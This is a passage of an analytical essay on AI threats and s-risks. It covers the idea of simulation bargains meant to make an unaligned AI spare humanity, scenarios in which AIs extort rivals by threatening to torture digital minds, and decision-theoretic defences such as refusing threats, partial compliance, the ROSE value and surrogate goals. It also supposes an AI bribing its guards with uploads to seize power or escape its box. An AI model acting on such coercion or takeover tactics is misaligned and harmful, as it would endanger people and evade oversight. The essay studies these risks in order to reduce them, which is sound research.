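People could make a similar offer to an AI that might otherwise kill them. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson and sets out a detailed version. If humanity eventually builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe, humanity could then run many simulations of civilisations about to build powerful AI. The simulations would be convincing enough that a young AI couldn't tell them from reality.

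In some of the simulations, an AI takes over. If it spares the people there and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. It must make this change before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is simulated. If it harms the people, or tries to find out before making the change, it gets at most a server to run on.

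An AI that takes over the real Earth won't know whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If it wants only planets, sparing people is worthwhile when the chance that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven.

Matolcsi says that the proposal isn't a threat, and in most cases the definition used here supports him. A simulated AI wouldn't have existed without the proposal, so if it refuses and ends up on a server, it is no worse off than it would have been by default. His version for AIs that care only about their own survival is closer to a threat. An AI that cooperates fully is certain to survive, while one that harms people unnecessarily has at most a 25 per cent chance. This is still an offer unless a short existence that ends in deletion is worse for the AI than never existing.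 Matolcsi rejects torture as a penalty because he thinks it would be wrong, and because a clever AI might refuse to give in to it anyway.

The AI researcher Nate Soares doubts that the plan would work. He argues that humanity's success or failure may already be almost fixed, leaving very few possible worlds in which people survive to keep their side of the bargain. If survival required 75 independent events to go well, each with even odds, its chance would be about one in 38 billion trillion. Even if the survivors owned all the matter within reach, they couldn't offer enough to secure a single star for people in the worlds where humanity failed. Matolcsi thinks the odds are far better than that. He also thinks the AI should consider how likely success looked 200 years ago, not only just before a takeover.

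Soares also points out that survivors would have to guess what the different AIs wanted. This is a serious problem for a purely acausal trade but a much smaller one for simulations, because the simulators can watch what each AI does and then let it use its ten planets as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone.

His remaining objection is that the survivors might prefer to keep the planets. Matolcsi replies that a few willing people could cover the cost, and he has pledged much of his own future wealth to it. These people are easier to predict than the basilisk because they can publish their intentions in advance, and Matolcsi wrote the post partly so that a future AI might read it. But by the time anyone has to give planets to the simulated AIs, the AIs that took over real worlds will already have decided whether to spare the people there. The people who made the pledge will have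 to keep it even though doing so won't save anybody.

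## How threats could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale

If those people broke their pledge, some simulated AIs would go without the planets they had earned, but nobody would suffer torture. An AI that tortured digital minds because a threat had failed would do far more harm. The argument that this harm could reach an astronomical scale has five steps:

1. Some agents will be able to create digital minds in vast numbers.
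2. Other agents will care what happens to those minds.
3. Threatening to make the minds suffer will therefore be a useful way to get things from the agents who care.
4. Some of these threats will fail.
5. Some threateners will carry out threats that have failed.

### How much suffering

Suppose an AI makes a million copies of someone and keeps them in constant agony for one year, running them at a thousand times the speed of a human brain. Together, the copies live through 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion subjective years. The eight billion people alive today live that many years in about six weeks. If they spent 1 per cent of their lives in agony, they would take twelve and a half years to experience as much agony as the copies do in one.

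That would be horrifying, but it would not meet Baumann's threshold for an s-risk. If the AI ran a billion copies for a thousand years, they would together live through a million billion years, as many as today's population would in 125,000 years.

A brain uses about 20 watts. If computers were as efficient as brains, running the million copies would take 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Running the billion copies would take about as much power as the whole world uses today. So the first step requires digital minds to be invented and somebody to control far more energy than anyone does now. But sunlight brings Earth nearly nine thousand times as much power as the world uses, and an agent that had settled other star systems would need only a tiny fraction of its energy to run the copies.

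Whether a future with this much suffering would be bad overall depends on what else is in it and on how heavily suffering counts relative to happiness. *Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) gives an example in which agents spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst threats they can, and everyone else spends the other 99 per cent as well as possible. If suffering and happiness count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 100 if nobody had carried out any threats. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing.

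On some moral views, even the remaining 99 per cent can't make up for the suffering. For example, one might think there is a limit to how much good extra happy lives can add, but no limit to how much bad extra miserable lives can add.

### Why threaten digital minds

Alice's button can't cost Bob more than $10,000, because that is all he has. If she instead threatens to harm digital minds that he cares about, only her computing power limits the harm, and she doesn't need to get near him or anything he owns.

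In a similar example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. According to Forethought, threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources than threatening to destroy something good or refusing to produce it. This is especially plausible for digital minds if Bob would give up more to prevent a year of torture than to secure a year of happiness.

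The threat is useless against someone who is indifferent to digital minds or sure that they can't feel. As more agents come to care about digital minds, Alice has more possible targets, but threatening them also makes her more enemies. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that agents with a shared value might retaliate together against anyone who threatens it. If Alice shares the value, carrying out the threat would also hurt her. So torture is probably a poor threat if nearly every powerful agent hates suffering, but the danger is greater if only a few do. An AI with human values would be in a bad position if all its rivals were indifferent to suffering.

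A threat that affects many people at once is also more likely to fail. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case in which Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. Each may hope that the others will pay, or fear that their money will be destroyed even if they pay, because somebody else refuses. Baumann thinks this could make extortion less attractive. If Alice demands money from all ten and each is independently 90 per cent likely to pay, there is only a 35 per cent chance that they all will. Threats against digital minds are likely to have this problem, because torturing a single mind distresses everyone who cares about it.

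### How capable agents could fail to agree

Alice and Bob would both prefer a deal to an executed threat, but there are several reasons why even very intelligent agents might fail to reach a deal.

Threats may be carried out because the two sides don't know enough about each other. Suppose half of Alice's targets would regard the torture of digital minds as a loss of 1,000, and the other half as a loss of only 200 because they doubt that digital minds feel very much. She can't tell which targets are which. Everyone believes that she will carry out the threat if they refuse, and doing so would cost her 50. If she demands 150, they all pay, and she gains 150 per target. If she demands 900, only half of them pay, but she gains 0.5 × 900 − 0.5 × 50 = 425 per target on average. She therefore demands 900 and carries out the torture half the time. If she knew how much each target cared, she could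 ask each for slightly less than the threatened loss, and she would never have to torture anyone.

A target who doubts that digital minds feel much can't escape a threat by telling the threatener so, because targets who care would say the same. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) that earlier research on programs that can read each other's commitments neglected such private information. In their framework, a program can commit to revealing this information under certain conditions. For example, a target's program might reveal how much the target cares only to a program that would not use this to demand more.

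That could prevent some conflicts, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* identifies two obstacles. Making and checking credible commitments may be too hard computationally. And when several powerful AIs first emerge, each may find it risky to adopt technology that makes cooperation easier. An AI that receives a copy of a rival's code must also check whether the rival is running that code.

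Commitments can themselves cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can build a successor that will always demand 60 per cent of it, but the other AI needs time to verify this. Each might therefore lock in its demand before learning that the other has done the same. The successors would then demand 120 per cent between them, and neither could back down.

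Locking in a demand can still be a reasonable gamble. Suppose two AIs split a resource equally, 50 each, if neither locks in a demand. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both do, they fight, which is as bad for each as losing 100. Locking in leaves an AI 10 better off if its rival hasn't locked in and 140 worse off if its rival has, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the rival has locked in is below one in fifteen. If each AI locks in one time in fifteen, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and they fight in one encounter out of 225. Making the fight worse for the AIs would make them more careful. But if the fight is terrible only for digital minds that neither AI cares about, they have no such reason to be careful.

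Several threateners can also make incompatible demands of one target. Suppose Bob has the deciding vote on which of two AIs will govern a planet, and each threatens to torture a million minds if he votes for the other. One threat will fail whatever he does. The AIs might outbid each other, in what *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls a threat auction. If one AI stops at four million minds and the other goes up to eight million, Bob may vote for the second, and the failed threat would then be against four million minds instead of one million.

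Baumann tentatively doubts that threat auctions work well. A target who faces many demands would have to give up a lot to satisfy them all, and has more reason to adopt a policy of never giving in. This argument is convincing when a dozen people each demand $1,000 from someone with $10,000, but less so for Bob's vote, because he has to vote for somebody and may lose very little by giving in to one of the AIs. Each AI may also make its threat before it knows about the other.

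Finally, agents who know everything about each other can still fight. Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) shows this with a model in which two states can hurt each other while they bargain, and fighting brings them only losses. In a simplified example, two AIs are dividing 100 units, and each loses 10 units in every round of fighting. Both expect that whichever asks for peace first will have to settle for 20, but that after one round of fighting they will settle for 50 each. Neither wants to settle for 20, so they fight and each end up with 40, even though an equal split at the start would have given them both 50.

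Slantchev's model also has peaceful outcomes, so it shows only that fully informed parties might fight. But a party could harm a rival by torturing minds the rival cares about, and the torture could continue until the two settled.

### From failed threats to executed ones

A threatener gains nothing directly by carrying out a failed threat, but she could still do it to protect her reputation, or because she follows an updateless policy or has made a binding commitment.

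A threat could lead to torture even if it succeeds. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that a threatener can show her commitment by carrying out part of a threat. An AI might torture a thousand minds to prove that it would torture a million. Even if the target then gives in, a thousand minds have suffered. This method doesn't work for threats that can be carried out only long after the conflict is over.

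How often targets refuse depends on how often threateners follow through, so it would be a mistake to estimate the two rates separately and multiply them. If threateners always follow through and 2 per cent of targets refuse, 2 per cent of threats end in torture. If threateners follow through only half the time, more targets will risk refusing. If 10 per cent do, 5 per cent of threats end in torture. For a given number of threats, unreliable threateners could therefore cause more suffering than reliable ones, although reliable ones would probably find it worthwhile to make more threats.

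### If the same agents made offers

The table uses a figure of a billion subjective years to compare a threat of torture with an offer to run happy minds on the same computers.

| | Target complies | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | A billion happy years if the AI keeps its promise | No minds |
| Threat | No minds | A billion years of torture if the AI carries it out |

Bargaining failures therefore matter much less for offers than for threats. If an AI misjudges how much a target cares about happy minds, or commits to an offer that is too low, the target refuses and nobody gets hurt. If two AIs bid for the same vote with offers, the losing AI keeps its resources. People who think it important to create happy lives may regret a failed offer because those lives weren't created.

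Offers can cause harm when they succeed. The people who guard an AI's computers might gladly help it take power in return for lives as uploads, leaving everyone else under the control of an AI that is indifferent to suffering. If the AI later uses suffering minds as workers, the offer will have contributed to a disaster without any need for a threat.

The rewards an AI promises may also be harmful in themselves. Forethought notes that people might create digital servants with bad lives if that benefited them. If a thousand helpers each received a thousand miserable servants for a thousand years, the servants would live through a total of a billion years, as many as the tortured copies. An AI could also offer revenge. DiGiovanni observes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. Someone who felt that way might help an AI in return for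 the torture of digital copies of an enemy. This would be an offer to the helper, since refusing would leave him no worse off, but keeping the promise would be as cruel as carrying out a threat.

These harms depend on what the AI wants help with or what it promises. An AI that asked for harmless help and offered to run happy minds would cause neither. A threat of torture, by contrast, causes suffering if the threatener carries it out after a refusal, even if she wants the concession for a good cause.

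### Reasons to doubt the argument

Perfect prediction would prevent failed threats, because a threatener has no reason to make a threat she knows won't work. If a threat does work, she has no reason to torture anyone. Baumann considers two agents that can simulate each other exactly. The threatener might see that the target will refuse, and not make the threat, or the target might see that the threatener will follow through, and give in. Nobody carries out a threat in either case, but Baumann sees no obvious way to tell which would happen, so he doesn't know whether better prediction favours threateners or targets.

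This is a good reason to expect fewer failures as agents get better at predicting each other, but they may never get close to perfect prediction. Threats that take little effort to carry out, like those of the ransomware gangs, can also be worth making even when most targets refuse. Better prediction would prevent many of these failures, because a threatener could threaten only the few who would give in.

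A more serious problem is that agents may have reasons not to use their predictions. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor can have the advantage. If an AI can read a human's intentions but the human can't read the AI's, the human can make a commitment knowing that the AI will see it and have to adapt. An updateless target might also decide to ignore any evidence that a threat is credible. So each side may try to commit before it learns what the other will do. If both do, they are in the same position as the two AIs that each demanded 60 per cent.

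Greater intelligence should help agents foresee this. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use methods that make conflict less harmful, even if nobody prompts them to. But the AIs, or the people in charge of them, might rule out these methods by making crude commitments too early. An AI might be excellent at most tasks and still reason badly about a new kind of bargaining.

Another objection is that agents generally pursue happiness and avoid suffering, so they seem more likely to create good outcomes deliberately than bad ones. 80,000 Hours' *'S-risks'* (2022) suggests that this may keep s-risks improbable. It also mentions the reply that a flourishing future may require justice and beauty as well as happiness, while severe suffering is enough to make a future bad. A better reply in the case of threats is that the threatener's aim is to win a concession, not to create suffering, and she would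 rather not use any resources on torture.

But the objection still has some force against large threats. People who want happy lives to exist will routinely spend resources on creating them, whereas a threatener spends resources on torture mainly when something has gone wrong. So even a future with many threats could contain far more happiness than suffering. Forethought's calculation suggests that such a future might be good overall for someone who weighs the two equally, but not for someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight.

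Most agents also have an interest in making extortion harder, since it destroys value overall and any of them might become a target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that some agents may refrain from extortion because they think that if they extorted others, agents who reason like them would extort them too. However, preventing extortion takes effort, which each agent would prefer to leave to the others. An agent that is confident it will always be the one making threats has no selfish reason to help. Forethought also doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last. Existing laws against blackmail don't cover every threat that could destroy value, which suggests that it may be hard to decide which threats to prohibit.

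We lack direct evidence that threats could lead to suffering on this scale. 80,000 Hours gives factory farming, wild animal suffering and slavery as precedents for s-risks, but none of these began as a threat. Hostage-taking is a closer comparison. Kidnappers sometimes kill a hostage when nobody pays, so people do carry out threats against someone their target loves. But a kidnapper risks prison and holds only a few hostages, while an AI might not risk punishment and could hold millions of minds.

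### Published estimates

In 2023, Rozas attributed to Baumann an estimate of one in a thousand or more for s-risks of every kind, including those that involve no threats. That estimate is a personal judgement. In 2022, 80,000 Hours guessed that outcomes worse than extinction were much less likely than extinction, but gave no number and said the subject was too neglected for anyone to be sure. In a 2023 guide, DiGiovanni also judged the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction.

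In a 2011 interview quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of very bad consequences from badly made AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, but he was discussing a machine trying to get rid of people, which would have less reason to keep anyone suffering than one trying to get something from them.

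A respondent to the forum question *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks* knows of no public estimates, but adds that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk regard conflict between advanced AIs as the most worrying s-risk. A respondent to *How likely are s-risks* also gives no number, but reports that many people consider s-risks very unlikely compared with either extinction or success in making AI safe, and suggests that the subject has been somewhat neglected as a result.

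Few people have studied threats in detail. Forethought says it has not looked into them closely, despite their importance. It adds that little public writing exists on the subject, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish when learning about threats can make them more likely.

Some people would ignore the risk because its probability may be tiny, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* objects that any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, seems arbitrary. This objection matters only if the probability really is that small. If Baumann is right, the risk is large enough to take seriously without it, since people insure their houses against risks of less than one in a thousand.

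Estimates of the chance that all five steps are true can vary widely. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 3 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it would be 1 in 100,000. There is too little evidence to say which figure is closer to the truth, particularly because the last two steps depend on how agents that don't yet exist would bargain with each other.

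## Refusing threats while accepting offers

A threatener who knows that her target will refuse gains nothing by threatening him, except perhaps a reputation with others. This suggests that anyone whom an AI might try to influence through digital minds should refuse every threat, however terrible, and accept any offer that is good enough. If others can predict that he will stick to this policy, they have a reason to make him offers but not to threaten him.

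The difficulty comes when someone makes a threat anyway. If B is sure that A will do him 10,000 worth of damage unless he gives up a violin worth 400 to him, refusing looks absurd.

### The argument from prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend refusing even then. Under functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a procedure that other people may have modelled. She asks which output would have the best results, including any effects of others having foreseen it.

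In their example, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it starts. She predicts people perfectly, and starts the program only if she foresees that the target will pay. A causal decision theorist who gets the blackmail letter would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. The blackmailer foresees this and sends her the letter, but would not send one to someone who would refuse to pay.

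*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein (2015), explains this as the difference between choosing acts and choosing policies. Paying is the better act once the letter has arrived, but a policy of refusing works better because it keeps the letter from being sent. Choosing policies is one of the two main ideas behind updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

The argument still works if the blackmailer makes a few mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, and paying costs $1,000 every time. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the target should refuse even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, the target would do better to pay.

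The same reasoning favours accepting offers, even when payment is due only after the benefit arrives. If a driver is good at judging who will pay, he would rescue a functional decision theorist from a desert in return for money on arrival, but leave a causal decision theorist behind.

### Giving in some of the time

B doesn't have to refuse every threat to make threatening him unprofitable, because A profits on average only if he gives in more than a third of the time. If he gives in 30 per cent of the time, she loses an average of 50 by threatening him. If she threatens him anyway, he still has a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the damage.

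*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) uses the ultimatum game to explain this kind of partial compliance. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who thinks $5 is fair could reject anything less. That gives proposers a reason to offer $5, but the responder gets nothing whenever someone offers $4.

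Samin's alternative, which he takes from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, is for the responder to accept $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if he accepts, so she can expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 and would do better to offer $5. The responder still usually gets $4. He can even accept an offer of $1 a little over half the time, since the proposer then expects just under $9 × 5/9 = $5. This helps when two people honestly disagree about what is fair, because most of their deals still go through.

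Samin applies the same rule to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a driver gets 5 if only the other swerves, both lose 100 if they crash, and a fair arrangement would be worth 2 to each. Someone facing a driver who has committed to going straight can swerve 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 she would have got by cooperating.

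A target can safely give in this often only because a crash would be so bad for the other driver. In the violin case, how often B can safely give in depends on how much A would lose by carrying out her threat.

| Cost to A of carrying out the threat | B must give in less often than |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83% of the time |
| 500 | 33% of the time |
| 5 | 0.5% of the time |

Threats to torture copies of digital minds are hard to deter if an AI loses almost nothing by carrying them out, because its targets have to refuse nearly every time to make the threats not worth making. The targets may also not know how much the AI would lose, and Samin advises people who know nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse.

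If B is willing to trade, he can give in to threats more often without encouraging them. If A could buy the violin for 600, B could give in almost 60 per cent of the time and A would still rather pay than threaten him. He must also refuse to trade with anyone who has threatened him. Otherwise, A could try a threat first and buy the violin if it failed.

Partial compliance can go wrong when the proposer can try again. She could offer $1, which the responder accepts just over half the time, and offer $5 if that is rejected, keeping about $7 on average. Samin proposes rejecting every offer until she will go no higher, and only then deciding at random whether to accept. One of his readers objected that a proposer may raise her offer because she has learned something new, and the responder can't always tell whether she has.

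### What counts as a fair deal

To use Samin's rule, people need an idea of what a fair deal would be, and some bargaining theories already include threats in their definition of fairness. The classic one is in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where each player first declares what they will do if talks fail. The players then cooperate to make their total payoff as large as possible and split the gains from agreeing equally.

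This example is simplified from *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021). Carol controls a sluice that feeds two watermills. When it is open, her mill earns 1 and Dan's earns 5, and when it is closed, neither earns anything. Carol declares that she will close it if talks fail. Failure would then leave both with 0, while agreement would give them 6 in total, which they split equally. Dan therefore pays Carol 2 to leave open a sluice that she would have left open anyway. If closing it also cost her 1, failure would leave her with −1. Agreement would then gain them 7 in total, or 3.5 each, so she would end up with 2.5.

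Nash's model may well describe how people with power over others get paid, but it would be a bad standard for AIs to follow. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the LessWrong user Diffractor points out that under this model, someone who invents an option they don't care about, but which the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. An AI could likewise profit from learning how to torture digital minds, even if it never tortured any.

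In 2022 Diffractor proposed an alternative called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It is the average result of two imaginary negotiations, each led by a different player. The leader chooses what to do, expecting the other player to respond in their own best interest. The leader can then pay the other player just enough to do what is best for the two of them together, and keep the rest of the gain. The other player can improve on the leader's plan, but must leave the leader as well off as that plan would have.

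If Carol leads, she can open the sluice and claim 1, because Dan would get 5 without any deal. Closing it would leave her nothing to claim. If Dan leads, he has to leave Carol the 1 she would earn by doing what suits her. Either way she gets 1 and he gets 5, so her ability to close the sluice earns her nothing.

Diffractor admits that threats can still benefit the threatener if they punish only some of the target's choices. The table applies both theories to the violin example. It assumes that B can only keep the violin or hand it over, and that A can choose whether the damage she does depends on his choice.

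| | A can't hurt B | A can do 10,000 of damage at a cost of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's model | B sells the violin for 700 | B hands over the violin and pays A 4,050 |
| ROSE value | B sells the violin for 400 | B sells the violin for 200 |

If A could do ten times the damage at the same cost, B would have to pay her 49,050 in Nash's model, while the ROSE price would stay at 200. The ROSE value therefore removes the reward for making a threat bigger, but leaves some reward for making one. It can also treat honest sellers harshly. At a price of 400, B gains nothing from a sale that is worth 600 to A and B together. A baker who would otherwise throw away unsold bread would get almost nothing for it.

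### The race to commit first

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer decides what to do by predicting how the target will respond. The example's conclusion depends largely on that assumption. She could instead resolve to threaten everyone and always follow through, whatever she predicts, in the hope that her targets will predict this and give in.

Someone from the Center on Long-Term Risk made this objection in reply to Samin. A target gains by ignoring what the threatener will do if the threatener then adapts, but a threatener gains in the same way if the target adapts to her. The table shows the possibilities for A and B.

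| | B always refuses | B gives in if A is sure to follow through |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens whatever B will do | A −500, B −10,000 | A +1,000, B −400 |
| A threatens only if B will give in | A 0, B 0 | Unclear |

Baumann found no obvious winner in the unclear case, even when each side can read the other's code. A's and B's decisions depend on each other.

Being stubborn is also a much better gamble for A than for B. It is worthwhile for her if the chance that he always refuses is below two-thirds. If a flexible A would threaten a flexible B, always refusing leaves him 400 better off when she is flexible and 9,600 worse off when she is stubborn, so it is worthwhile for him only if the chance that she is stubborn is below 4 per cent.

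Samin replies that it shouldn't matter who commits first. If B treats a threatener who can't back down exactly like one who can, the threatener gains nothing by making herself unable to back down. Another reader argues that a driver should obviously swerve for a boulder rolling towards the car, which can't back down either, so threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answers that one should swerve for natural boulders, but not for a boulder that somebody sent, or became, because they expected people to swerve.

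That distinction is sensible if the target can make it, but a threatener could hide the origin of her commitment or send a messenger with no authority to negotiate. Samin also doesn't explain why A should give way to B's policy rather than B to A's. Nobody seems to have a formal version of these decision theories that could be used to derive the result, and one reader recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

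*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives one reason to expect threateners to back down. An updateless agent may consider that, before she knew her position, she was as likely to become a target as a threatener. With equal chances of being A or B, she could expect 300 from either a successful threat or a sale. Since a failed threat would leave them 10,500 worse off, she should prefer a world in which people trade. This argument will persuade only agents who reason this way and expect others to decide as they do.

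Refusing threats is therefore likely to work well if the threatener first checks whether the target would give in, but likely to go very badly if the threatener has stopped checking.

### Refusing together

Targets are more likely to deter threats if they act together. Suppose A can't tell which of a hundred violin owners would refuse. If 40 would give in, she gains 10,000 by threatening them all, and the 60 who refuse are harmed. If only 30 would give in, she loses 5,000 and has no reason to threaten anyone. So one person's refusal may achieve nothing unless enough others refuse too. If owners could make their policies visible, A would threaten only those who would give in, so each refuser would be safe regardless of what the others did.

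Joint promises to refuse threats are hard to keep. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms for hostages, but only the United States and Britain kept to it.

Targets can also punish anyone who makes a threat, whether or not it is carried out. A penalty of 1,000 for every threat would make A's threat worthless even if everyone gave in. With smaller penalties, targets can still refuse less often without encouraging more threats, so fewer threats end in harm.

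Kohlberg and Neyman's 2017 working paper, an earlier version of their work, gives an idea of how much punishment could achieve. It considers a regulator who can stop a large number of people from earning anything. In a model that extends Nash's to many players, this power is worth about a quarter of everything those people produce. If the regulator expects that withholding approval without good reason would bring a punishment equal to half the damage done, the value of his position falls by three-quarters. Competition helps even without punishment. Two regulators' positions are together worth 42 per cent of output if people need approval from both, but about 8.5 per cent if they need it from only one. Likewise, an AI that alone controlled access to uploading would be in a much stronger position than one with a rival.

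### Threats that come anyway

Some threateners will misjudge their targets, however well the targets coordinate. B should refuse on principle only if few threateners would threaten him whatever his policy. The limit is 4 per cent of threateners in the violin case, but it would be 0.04 per cent if A threatened harm worth 1,000,000 to B. The argument for refusing is therefore weakest against the largest threats. Even a functional decision theorist would give in to a large enough threat from someone who predicts badly, which gives threateners a reason to seem like careless predictors.

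Refusing to pay can't deter someone who would torture digital minds for pleasure anyway. Paying her to stop counts as accepting an offer, and may be worthwhile if she would really stop.

States threaten people with punishment too, so a policy of refusing every threat would mean ignoring just laws. Samin thinks punishments meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter people, who would overthrow a government that imposed unfair ones. A reader replied that a state has good reason to punish anyone who defies it, as a warning to everyone else, so a smart individual should take the threat seriously. These claims are compatible, because Samin is describing a whole population that refuses, while the reader is describing one person who refuses alone. It seems best to exempt threats that people in the target's position would want to exist, such as fines for not paying taxes that everyone benefits from.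 A bank that will repossess a house if its owner stops paying the mortgage isn't a problem for the policy, because it would do so to get its money back, not to frighten anyone.

A target may also mistake an offer for a threat, since it can be hard to find out what the other side would have done by default. Someone who wrongly rejected the upload offer would end up with 40 instead of 980. If an AI offers to close a cruel business and the target wrongly refuses, the workers there go on suffering.

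Accepting only some offers to close cruel businesses can help without making it profitable to be an impostor. Suppose an impostor would have to spend 200 to set up a cruel business, and she hopes to get 1,000 for closing it. She profits on average only if people pay more than one time in five. If they pay slightly less often, she should expect to lose money, but nearly a fifth of the genuine businesses still close.

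### Who suffers when a target refuses

Someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer risks her own money, whereas ignoring a threat of simulated punishment risks the torture of minds that had no say in the matter. Even if B is entitled to risk his own house, it is much less clear that he may put a million other people at risk.

Governments face a similar problem with hostages. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, terrorists capture an American journalist and demand $1 million. Refusing would harm the journalist, but the government may still be right to refuse even if it values her life at far more than $1 million, because paying would strengthen the group and encourage others to take hostages. Baumann favours never paying, although he thinks this depends on the circumstances rather than on principle.

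But she has also benefited somewhat from the policy. Before her capture, it made her less likely to be a target, and she might have agreed to it when she took the job. This defence does not apply to a mind that a threatener creates to torture. The policy never protected that mind, which would not have existed without the threat.

So a defence of refusing has to appeal to the number of minds that suffer overall, and refusing doesn't always reduce that number. Suppose that if targets always gave in, there would be 1,000 threats a year, and ten would still end in torture because a message went astray or two threateners made incompatible demands. If targets always refused, there might be only five threats, all from people who had misjudged their targets or didn't care. Even if all five were carried out, refusing would have halved the number of cases. But if there were 20 such threats and all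 were carried out, refusing would have doubled it. The targets would still have kept everything the threateners demanded, so a policy can be good for them in that respect but bad for the minds used to threaten them.

What the threatener wants also matters, because giving in to a demand for power may cause more suffering than it prevents, even if it encourages no further threats. Handing over a violin gives A nothing that she could use to hurt anyone, but someone who lets an AI out of its box to save a million copies may give it the power to torture a billion.

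A target who cares about digital minds can count their suffering as a loss when deciding whether to refuse threats. Suppose he considers the torture as bad as a loss of 1,000,000, and giving in means a loss of 400. He should then adopt a policy of refusing only if fewer than one threatener in 2,500 would threaten him regardless. If he cares so little that he counts the same torture as a loss of 10,000, the threshold rises to one in 25. Refusal is therefore easiest for people who care least about the victims. Threateners also have the least to gain from targeting such people, which gives a kind person an uncomfortable reason to let someone callous negotiate for her.

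A refusal is easier to excuse if the threatener is to blame for the torture and failing to prevent harm is not as bad as doing it. But B would need a better reason to let a million minds suffer for the sake of a violin, and the most plausible one is that giving in would lead to more suffering elsewhere. Some people would say that even this is not enough, because it is wrong to abandon these victims to protect others. They would have to accept that giving in may create more victims, since some of the threats it encourages will be refused and carried out.

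The case for refusing is strongest when threateners can see the policy in advance, few would ignore it, and giving in would make them more dangerous. It is weakest when a threatener didn't know about the policy and wants something trivial. But an exception for ignorant threateners would give every threatener a reason to stay ignorant or pretend to be. A policy of refusing also does nothing to reduce the suffering caused by the threats it doesn't prevent, so some researchers would rather redirect threats to something harmless.

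## Surrogate goals that redirect threats to something harmless

A target could adopt an extra goal that it has no real reason to care about, hoping that threateners will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on game theory and AI, proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann called the extra goal a *surrogate goal* in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

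His example is an agent who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so anyone able to kill her can demand money from her. She changes her goals so that she also cares very strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. If this works, people who want her money will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay, because she now finds the sphere horrifying. But if she refuses and they carry out the threat, they will make the sphere and she will still be alive.

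In the violin case, suppose B comes to dislike some harmless object as much as he dislikes 10,000 worth of damage, and that making the object would cost A 500, the same as doing the damage. The table lists the value of each outcome for B according to what he originally cared about.

| | B gives in | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens damage | A +1,000, B −400 | A −500, B −10,000 |
| A threatens to make the object | A +1,000, B −400 | A −500, B 0 |

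If B gives in half the time, A gains 250 on average from either threat. B's average loss falls from 5,200 to 200.

A suitable surrogate for the threatened torture of digital minds might be a long, meaningless calculation. It could use the same computers and electricity as the torture, but nobody would suffer if the threatener ran it. So a surrogate goal could protect minds that a policy of refusing threats would leave at risk.

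Baumann points out that a target with a surrogate goal may still hand over resources, and that a malicious agent may grow more powerful by collecting them. He suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences. He also doubts that people could give themselves such goals, though he wonders whether anger at the burning of flags or holy books works a little like one. Someone threatened with simulated punishment could promise to take a meaningless calculation just as seriously, but others would have little reason to believe him. An AI negotiating for him might be more convincing if its designers had given it the surrogate goal.

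### What a surrogate goal has to do

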